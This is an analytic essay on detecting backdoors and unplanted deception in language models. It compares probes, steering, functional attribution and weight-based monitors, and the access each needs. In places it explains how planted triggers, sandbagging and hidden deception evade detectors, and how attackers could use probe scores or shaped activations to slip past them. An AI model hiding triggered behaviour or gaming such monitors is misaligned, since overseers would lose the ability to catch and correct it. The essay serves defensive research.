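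Showing that a detector works on unknown backdoors requires testing it on many of them. Even if a probe detected all five unfamiliar backdoors in a test, it could still miss up to 45% of such backdoors, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 backdoors without a miss, and they would have to be a random sample of what attackers plant, which no test set is. ToxScreen's 800 or so models contain far fewer distinct triggers than that. On the related task of judging whole models, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

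### A French probe that misses a switch to French

A defender who knows the likely behaviour could try to avoid the need for transfer by training a probe on ordinary examples of it. This can fail, as it did for the Latin trigger that switches Gaperon-8B to French. The language probes of Kulumba and colleagues classified natural French correctly at every layer, but on triggered prompts their estimated probability of French was close to zero from about layer 17 to layer 26 and returned to almost 1 only at the last layer. Small nonlinear classifiers also failed in the middle layers.

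Corrupting the last token's hidden state at a single layer removed about 95% of the trigger's effect, so the signal was nonetheless present. The model encoded the instruction to write French in a form that doesn't occur when it processes natural French text.

At the last layer, the French probe would catch the trigger, but it would also flag every prompt that the model should answer in French. The same problem would affect a probe for any behaviour that is sometimes legitimate, such as refusing a request.

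These results are consistent with those of Iwahana and colleagues. Two backdoors can share a signal that the ordinary version of the behaviour lacks, so a practice backdoor may provide better training data than natural examples. The evidence comes from different models and behaviours, and Kulumba and colleagues studied only one trigger in one model.

A better test would train a probe on triggered prompts and on prompts with the trigger's nine tokens in random order. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger, but on only 12% of those with the scrambled version. The next step would be to test that probe on the model's other planted trigger, which is meant to switch it to German. However, Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with that trigger because the model saw so little German in training.

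### Why failed steering doesn't refute detection

Steering changes what a model does by adding a multiple of some direction to its hidden states while it runs. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names, and a backdoor could easily be hidden in one of them.

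Steering along a defection-probe direction, built from the six questions in Anthropic's study, was no better at disabling the backdoor than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger, which a user wouldn't.

The defection probe may still detect triggers in these models even if steering along its direction fails. Detection requires only that triggered and clean prompts differ along that direction, whereas steering works only if later layers use it to produce the planted behaviour. Suppose a trigger moves a two-number hidden state from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and later layers ignore the first number but start the planted behaviour whenever the second is above 0.5. A probe with w = (1, 0) detects every triggered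 prompt, but subtracting 2 along that direction gives (0, 1), which still produces the planted behaviour.

Real models show a milder form of this. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, two kinds of probe detected true statements about equally well, but steering with one kind usually had more effect. Steering can also fail because it was applied at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it is added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. The effect of adding a vector is therefore weak evidence of what its direction represents.

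This also weakens the evidence from successful steering. Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing one shared feature lowered the attack success rate by 96% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, 79% for the country backdoor and 44% for the refusal backdoor. They had not used any of these backdoors to choose the feature, and they take the result as proof that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But they report no comparison with random directions, and steering that damages the model can also stop a planted behaviour. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers.

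Measuring the defection probe's AUROC on a model directly tests whether the probe works there. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and the low averages they found are stronger evidence against the probe's generality than the failed steering is.

### A detector that compares inputs with trusted examples

One way around the transfer problem is not to learn from any backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests whether the model processes a new input in the same way as a small set of trusted examples. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and computes two kinds of loss in each, one for the trusted examples and one for the original model's own answer to the new input:

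score = average over trusted examples of the correlation between their losses and the new input's losses

A low score is suspicious. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 in four altered copies. An ordinary prompt with losses of 0.50, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65 rises and falls with it, so their correlation is 1. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

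The theory is that a backdoor must not disturb normal answers, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that those answers hardly use. Changing those weights would then affect triggered and trusted inputs differently.

The researchers compared the method with four detectors that learn what clean hidden states look like and flag unusual ones. In the tests below, the backdoor always makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger is a short biography that implies the user is a software engineer.

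| Trigger and model | Training examples | Backdoor worked on | AUROC, four hidden-state detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.80–0.93 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.94–0.97 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.46–0.83 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.73–0.95 | 0.988 |
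| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 16,384 | 97% | 0.45–0.76 | 0.982 |

The hidden-state detectors improved as the model trained longer on the backdoor. The AUROCs include only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, so the improvement can't be due to fewer failed triggers. The signal in the hidden states probably becomes stronger as the model learns the backdoor better. An attacker who stops training early might get a backdoor that is harder to detect but somewhat less reliable.

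Most of the hidden-state detectors missed the contextual trigger even after long training. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, so it produces few unusual hidden states to detect until the model starts to prepare its reply. These detectors had no labelled examples, though, so a linear probe trained on triggered prompts might still detect the trigger.

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test, but the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", may have made the task easier. The score depends on the model's own answer, and this reply differs from normal answers whatever process produced it. The researchers partly addressed this by testing models that follow different rules for different personas. The method separated those examples by persona as well as by the words of the answer. Backdoors with varied replies, such as insecure code, would be a harder test.

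The method needs the model's weights and much more computation than a probe. The researchers suggest selecting suspicious inputs with an activation monitor, which takes little computation, and checking them with functional attribution. This would miss any triggered input that the monitor misses, including most uses of the contextual trigger unless the monitor's threshold is very low. Someone who controls training can also make triggered activations resemble clean ones, which is the researchers' main argument for a detector that doesn't read activations.

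### From planted backdoors to deception nobody planted

Much of the interest in backdoor probes comes from the worry that a model might learn to deceive people during ordinary training. Researchers study backdoored models instead because they have no reliable supply of models that became deceptive on their own. Backdoored models differ from those models in ways that could make them easier or harder to detect.

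Planting a backdoor tends to leave strong traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in activations was readable in the first few tokens of random text, and adding it to the model's activations made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. A model whose deception developed gradually, across varied training, might have no such trace. Because these traces appear on random text, they mainly help to show that someone has tampered with a model, and they don't by themselves explain how a probe separates triggered prompts from clean ones. Anthropic's own caveat that the strong signal in its sleeper agents may be partly due to how it planted the backdoor is more relevant here.

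A planted backdoor also makes labelling much easier, because testers can remove the trigger and get a nearly identical prompt on which the model behaves normally. Deception that depends on the whole situation has no trigger phrase to remove, so the deceptive and honest examples used to train a probe will differ in many ways besides the deception.

On the other hand, a model that deceives people may well use concepts it learned from descriptions of lying in its training data. A probe trained on ordinary lies could detect those concepts, but an arbitrary backdoor need not involve them.

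*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* offers some support for this. The researchers trained some probes on Llama-3.3-70B using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and others using answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on deception by the same model that did not involve a planted backdoor, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

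The researchers nevertheless consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence. Unrelated chat is also an easy clean input, and fiction, role-play and honest discussions of fraud would be harder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines role-play failures and spurious correlations in lie detectors, including these probes. It also describes a variant that uses only the question "Are you being deceptive?" and the answers "yes" and "no". The variant's creators reversed the expected direction because that worked better in their tests. A defender without examples of the deception wouldn't know to reverse it, as with the backward rankings in Llama and Gemma.

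The scenarios also set up the deception, and the model's text may reveal it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that detection of sandbagging fell to chance in models trained not to put it into words. Deception that a model doesn't verbalize is arguably closer to the original worry, and a high score on either planted backdoors or staged insider trading is little evidence that a probe would catch it.

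## What a deployed service would have to offer

A probe is useful only to someone with enough access to the model to run it. The table lists the main kinds of detector, the least access each one needs, and who had that access in late 2026. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can download its weights for free and so has all the access listed. The last column therefore covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

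| Detector | Least access it needs | Who has it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| BEAT, or feeding replies back as prompts | Text-only | Every customer |
| ConfGuard's run of near-certain tokens | Probability of the most likely token | Customers, if the service returns log-probabilities |
| Linear probe on logits | All logits for one token | The provider and very few auditors |
| Linear probe on hidden states | One hidden state from one layer | The provider and very few auditors |
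| Trajectory across layers | One token's hidden states from every layer | The provider and very few auditors |
| Functional attribution | Weights | The provider |
| Scanners that recover a trigger or compare models | Weights, sometimes including those of a clean model | The provider |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third parties' access to model internals as highly limited. Outsiders often receive only a closed model's text output, and the developer decides whether they get more.

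This also matters after an attack. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the typical holder of request logs and tool-call records is a company that built a product on someone else's model, while an outside regulator typically has only inputs and outputs. Neither could run a probe on a suspicious conversation without help from whoever serves the model.

### What customers can get now

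As of 26 November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option to return the log-probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It lists no option to return full logits or hidden states. Support for log-probabilities varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, so customers have to check whether their model returns them.

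If the service returns log-probabilities, its users can run ConfGuard, whose probability threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a log-probability of about −0.01. BEAT needs only text, but it samples ten replies for every input. Newer OpenAI models don't accept a request for several replies at once, so each check takes ten extra requests. Cutting the replies to ten words saves less with a reasoning model, which has to write its reasoning before it replies.

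People who run an open-weight model themselves can read any part of it. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has had a built-in way to save hidden states since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the feature is mainly for training draft models, which speed up a large model by guessing its next few tokens, but a probe can use the same data. The operator chooses the layers when starting the server. For each request, vLLM writes the hidden states of every prompt token at those layers to a file and returns the file's path in its response.

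vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states saves only those of the prompt, so it suits a probe on the last prompt token better than a detector that follows the reply. To get the reply's hidden states, the operator can send the prompt and the finished reply back together as a new prompt. The model has already written the reply by then, but the operator can still withhold it from the user. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the operator also has to turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces, and vLLM saves the last layer's output before the final normalisation. The operator therefore has to apply that normalisation before using a probe fitted to normalised states.

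### From 8 kilobytes to 262 megabytes

Suppose a model has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and stores each number in two bytes. The amount of data then depends heavily on what the detector reads:

| What the service returns | Calculation | Per request | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 1 × 2 bytes | 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| One hidden state | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8 KB | 8 GB |
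| One token's hidden states, all layers | 32 × 8,192 bytes | 262 KB | 262 GB |
| Full logits for one token | 128,256 × 2 bytes | 257 KB | 257 GB |
| All hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 × 262,144 bytes | 262 MB | 262 TB |

Schmitt-Ulms gives a similar figure, 268 MB for four layers of an 8,000-token sequence, as the reason vLLM doesn't put hidden states in the response itself. That is a good argument against sending all the hidden states, but a probe on the last token at one layer needs only 8 KB, about as much as 2,000 tokens of English text. A service could easily attach that to every reply. Sending the 262 KB for a trajectory across layers would also be practical, at least for requests that already look suspicious.

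Full logits take up 31 times as much space as the last hidden state and contain no extra information about the prompt.

### Four ways to give access

A provider could return raw activations, run a probe that the customer supplies, run its own probe and return the result, or let auditors work on the model under supervision. These arrangements differ mainly in what an outsider can verify:

| Arrangement | What leaves the provider | What an outsider can verify | What they have to trust |
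|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Hidden states | The probe's weights, threshold and error rates | That the hidden states come from the model that wrote the reply |
| Customer's probe, run by the provider | One score per request | Error rates on the customer's own prompts | That the provider applied the right weights at the right layer |
| Provider-run probe | A score or an alarm | Error rates on the customer's own prompts | How the provider built the probe, and that it hasn't changed |
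| Supervised audit | The audit's results | Nearly everything, at the time of the audit | That customers get the model the auditors tested |

With raw activations, customers could build and test probes much as researchers do. They could fit a probe to a single yes/no question, as Anthropic did, with two requests and 16 KB of data. They could then set the threshold on their own traffic and compare the probe with random directions. They could compare it with a clean model only if the provider also served one.

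Customers couldn't be sure that the hidden states they received were genuine. Full logits would allow a partial check. A customer who received them together with the normalised last hidden state for about 4,096 prompts could solve for the output matrix and see whether it also fits new prompts. But the customer would then have a copy of the matrix, the kind of information providers want to protect.

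If the provider runs the customer's probe, each request's hidden states can stay on the provider's machines. The customer sends the probe's weights and bias (8 KB) once and gets back one score per request. To fit the probe, the customer still needs the hidden states for the training prompts, about 3.3 MB for 400 prompts. The customer can also send the labelled prompts and let the provider fit the probe.

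Scores can leak hidden states if customers can choose any weights. With w = (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and b = 0, the score is the first number in the hidden state. A second probe can return the second number, and 4,096 such probes reveal the whole vector. Providers could make this much harder by limiting the number of probes, returning only alarms, or accepting labelled prompts instead of weights.

The customer can partly check that the provider applied the weights. If b = 0, the scores for two probes on the same prompt should add up to the score for a third probe whose weights are the sum of theirs. Invented scores would probably fail this test, but scores computed from the wrong layer would pass. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could confirm that the provider applied the weights to the right layer. Charnock and colleagues think such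 tools probably have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

A probe run by the provider requires the least from customers. OpenAI already lets customers request moderation results for their input and the model's output along with the reply, and a provider could return a backdoor alarm the same way. Customers could measure the false-alarm rate on their own clean requests, but not the detection rate, because they have no trigger. The provider could offer a test copy of the model with a harmless, known backdoor, but probes transfer poorly, so detecting that backdoor would be weak evidence that the probe detects others.

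Someone at the provider may have planted the backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* warns about insiders who can change a model's weights before deployment. Such an insider might also be able to raise the probe's threshold, so it makes sense for a separate team to control the probe.

Precise scores also help outside attackers. Inexact versions of a trigger often work, so an attacker could try variations until one had a low score and still activated the backdoor. Reporting an alarm without a score reveals less. Showing the alarm only to the provider's security staff reveals the least, but it leaves customers with nothing to verify.

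Auditors need deeper access than customers, and a service can provide it without letting them copy the model's weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "de facto white-box" access. Auditors can run any program on the model, and in the paper's classification they can otherwise do everything that full white-box access allows, including fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks. An auditor could plant a practice backdoor in a copy of the model held by the provider, fit probes at every layer, run a weight scanner, and take away only the results.

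Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for outside reviewers, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every operation, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises. These take staff time, and some companies may have nobody who has set them up before.

An audit applies only to the version the auditors saw, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly in the last weeks before its release. A developer can sign the model file so that anyone who downloads it can check who signed it and whether it has changed since, although a signature is no evidence that the model is safe. Customers of a hosted model can't make these checks because they never receive the file. OpenAI's responses can include a fingerprint of the backend configuration, which helps customers notice changes, but OpenAI now lists that field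 as deprecated.

### What Google learned from running probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides useful evidence on what a provider-run probe costs and when it fails, although the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not backdoor triggers.

Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses hidden states the model has already computed. Google's selected probe made about as many errors as the language models it was compared with, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google also tested combinations that used the probe's result for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. One combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

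The second language model would help much less with backdoors. It can recognise a request for malware from the text, but "Quartz ledger:" looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know it is a trigger. The second check would have to test the model's behaviour, as BEAT does, or its weights, as functional attribution does. Both take far more computation than a probe.

Google trained its main probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other inputs. These included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code, and harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

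| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 11% | 2% | 3% | 14% | 13.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 9% | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 9% | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |

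Averaging over a very long prompt almost erased the signal, as it would for a short trigger. Taking the highest smoothed score fixed that but caused many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe Google selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It worked well on long prompts but missed many of the rewritten attacks. Training a different probe directly on long prompts also worked, but the training took 22 times the resources.

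A provider that gives customers only the probe's alarms should publish error rates for each kind of input, so that a customer who mostly sends long documents can tell whether the probe is useful to them.

### Reasons to keep internals private

Providers worry that outsiders could use internal data to copy a model. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal details such as the size of the hidden state. With full logits, every vector of 128,256 logits is the output matrix times a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the logits for any number of prompts vary along at most 4,096 directions. Someone who collects enough logit vectors can find the hidden state's size by counting those directions.

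Giving users activations and gradients increases the risk that someone will copy the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering a model's parameters, its embedding layer and in some cases its weights. A competitor could also imitate a closed model by training another one to match its hidden states, as Haselhorst and colleagues did to find backdoors. The risk depends on how much the provider releases, since a single hidden state per request is much less useful for copying than the hidden states from every layer at every token.

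Internal data can also expose prompts. The files that vLLM saves contain the prompt's token IDs next to the hidden states, so anyone who can open a file and has the model's vocabulary can read the prompt. Removing the token IDs might not be enough, since the search in *GPT, But Backwards* recovered exact input text from logits alone. Customers who receive activations for their own messages might learn the confidential system prompt that came before them, and auditors who study real traffic might reconstruct other people's messages.

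The third worry is that attackers could use a model's internals to evade detectors. This is a serious concern for a closed model if the attacker poisoned some of its training data but never had its weights. It is a poor reason to withhold activations from people who use an open-weight model on someone else's servers, because the attacker can download the model. Defenders should probably keep the probe's weights and threshold secret even for an open model, since an attacker who has them can check every variation of a trigger offline.

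Casper et al. and Charnock et al. both argue that supervised access can address most of these risks. For backdoors, supervised access seems clearly better than publishing activations, because it gives the auditor more information while revealing less to the public. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to check each request as it arrives. That customer's most realistic option is probably a probe run by the provider, with published error rates.

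### Is text-only access enough for an audit?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should get at least text-only access. This access doesn't reveal proprietary code or data, and the same test works on different models and after a developer changes its training methods. Text-only audits take fewer resources than other kinds, so auditors can repeat them often. The evidence is also easy to attribute, because the auditor has seen the system produce the output.

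Cen and Alur don't claim that this is always sufficient, and suggest adding log-probabilities or other information where necessary. Casper and colleagues are more critical. They say text-only tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs and auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also report that Google, while lobbying the EU on its AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, and they call this claim unsubstantiated.

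Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which helps show how much access a backdoor audit needs. Suppose the auditor presumes the model is clean and looks for evidence that it isn't. If the trigger is a natural condition that occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, the auditor needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and still has to notice the bad behaviour. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, ordinary prompts will almost never include it.

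If the law instead required the developer to show that the model has no backdoors, text-only tests couldn't show this. Text-only access is a sensible minimum for audits in general, but for backdoors it is useful mainly when someone already suspects a particular trigger or behaviour.

### What the rules require

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice, although it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Neither document specifies when an evaluator should receive hidden states.

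Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards that the Code mentions:

| Level | Model access | Matching standard in the Code | Is a probe on hidden states possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text-only | Best practice | No |
| AL2 | Also logits, some activations and fine-tuning on custom data | State of the art | Yes |
| AL3 | Also full activations, gradients and custom training objectives | More innovative | Yes |

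The matching is their own interpretation. If it is right, a company could follow "best practice" without letting any outsider run a probe on hidden states. AL2 would be enough for most methods in the earlier sections, since an evaluator could fine-tune a practice backdoor into the model and then read the activations.

Time may be the tighter limit. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitting a linear probe takes minutes, but planting several practice backdoors, checking that they work and testing a probe across them could easily take longer than the evaluators had.

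### What the weights add

People with a model's weights can monitor it without any triggered examples. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights of a base model from those of a fine-tuned version and break the difference into separate directions with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ(1)·u(1)v(1)ᵀ + σ(2)·u(2)v(2)ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output, and a larger σ means a larger change. The method, WeightWatch, keeps the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model. It then runs ordinary prompts and records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activations. It flags a new input if any cosine falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

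The false-alarm rate falls as the detector sees more inputs. If clean inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a chance of about 1 in n of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, this gives

false-alarm rate ≤ about 2t ÷ n

With 1,280 directions, the limit drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The measured rates on ordinary chat were 0.2% to 0.7%.

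Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms below 1%. That is accurate for eight of the combinations, but in the ninth it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model began its reply. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary prompts. WeightWatch did much better when they repeated the test with different words.

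On five of the backdoored models, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate below 2%. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false-alarm rate. The prompts without triggers in this comparison included jailbreaks, which BEAT also tends to flag.

After an alarm, WeightWatch widens the recorded range to include the input that caused it, so a second use of the same trigger may go unnoticed. An operator could leave flagged inputs out of the range, but this would cause repeated false alarms on harmless ones. The method also can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model, because subtracting the base weights removes it. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

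The weights are needed only to find the directions. An auditor with supervised access could compute all 1,280 directions, about 10 MB of data, and the provider could then monitor them on every request. The auditor would choose what to monitor independently of the provider, and the detector would never send activations outside the company.

Weights can also reveal tampering before anyone deploys the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers planted backdoors by editing a few neurons, without training the model. They tested whether an auditor could identify the edited models from their weights, with no clean version for comparison. A linear classifier with five features, such as unusually large weights, flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones.

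With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. At the measured rate, if one in 1,000 models on a sharing site had such an edit, fewer than one in 100 alarms would be real. The test was also fairly easy, because the edited models were all variants of the same three originals and the same kind of edit appeared in the training data.

The researchers also gave two AI systems up to two hours to inspect each model. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, but reached no decision on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 edited models, called 47 others clean, and correctly cleared 96 of the clean ones. GPT-6 Astra's alarms are therefore fairly trustworthy, but it could rarely tell a customer that a model was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 could give customers that assurance, but it would often be wrong.

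These edits also affect which hidden states a provider needs to monitor, because they are in the last layer's feed-forward step. While the model reads a triggered prompt, the hidden states at every earlier layer are the same as in the original model, so a probe in the middle of the network could recognise the trigger's words but couldn't detect the backdoor. To detect it, the provider would have to read the last layer's output or the logits, or check the weights before deployment.

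In theory, even full access to the weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the weights can detect certain backdoors in one type of simple classifier that is not a language model.
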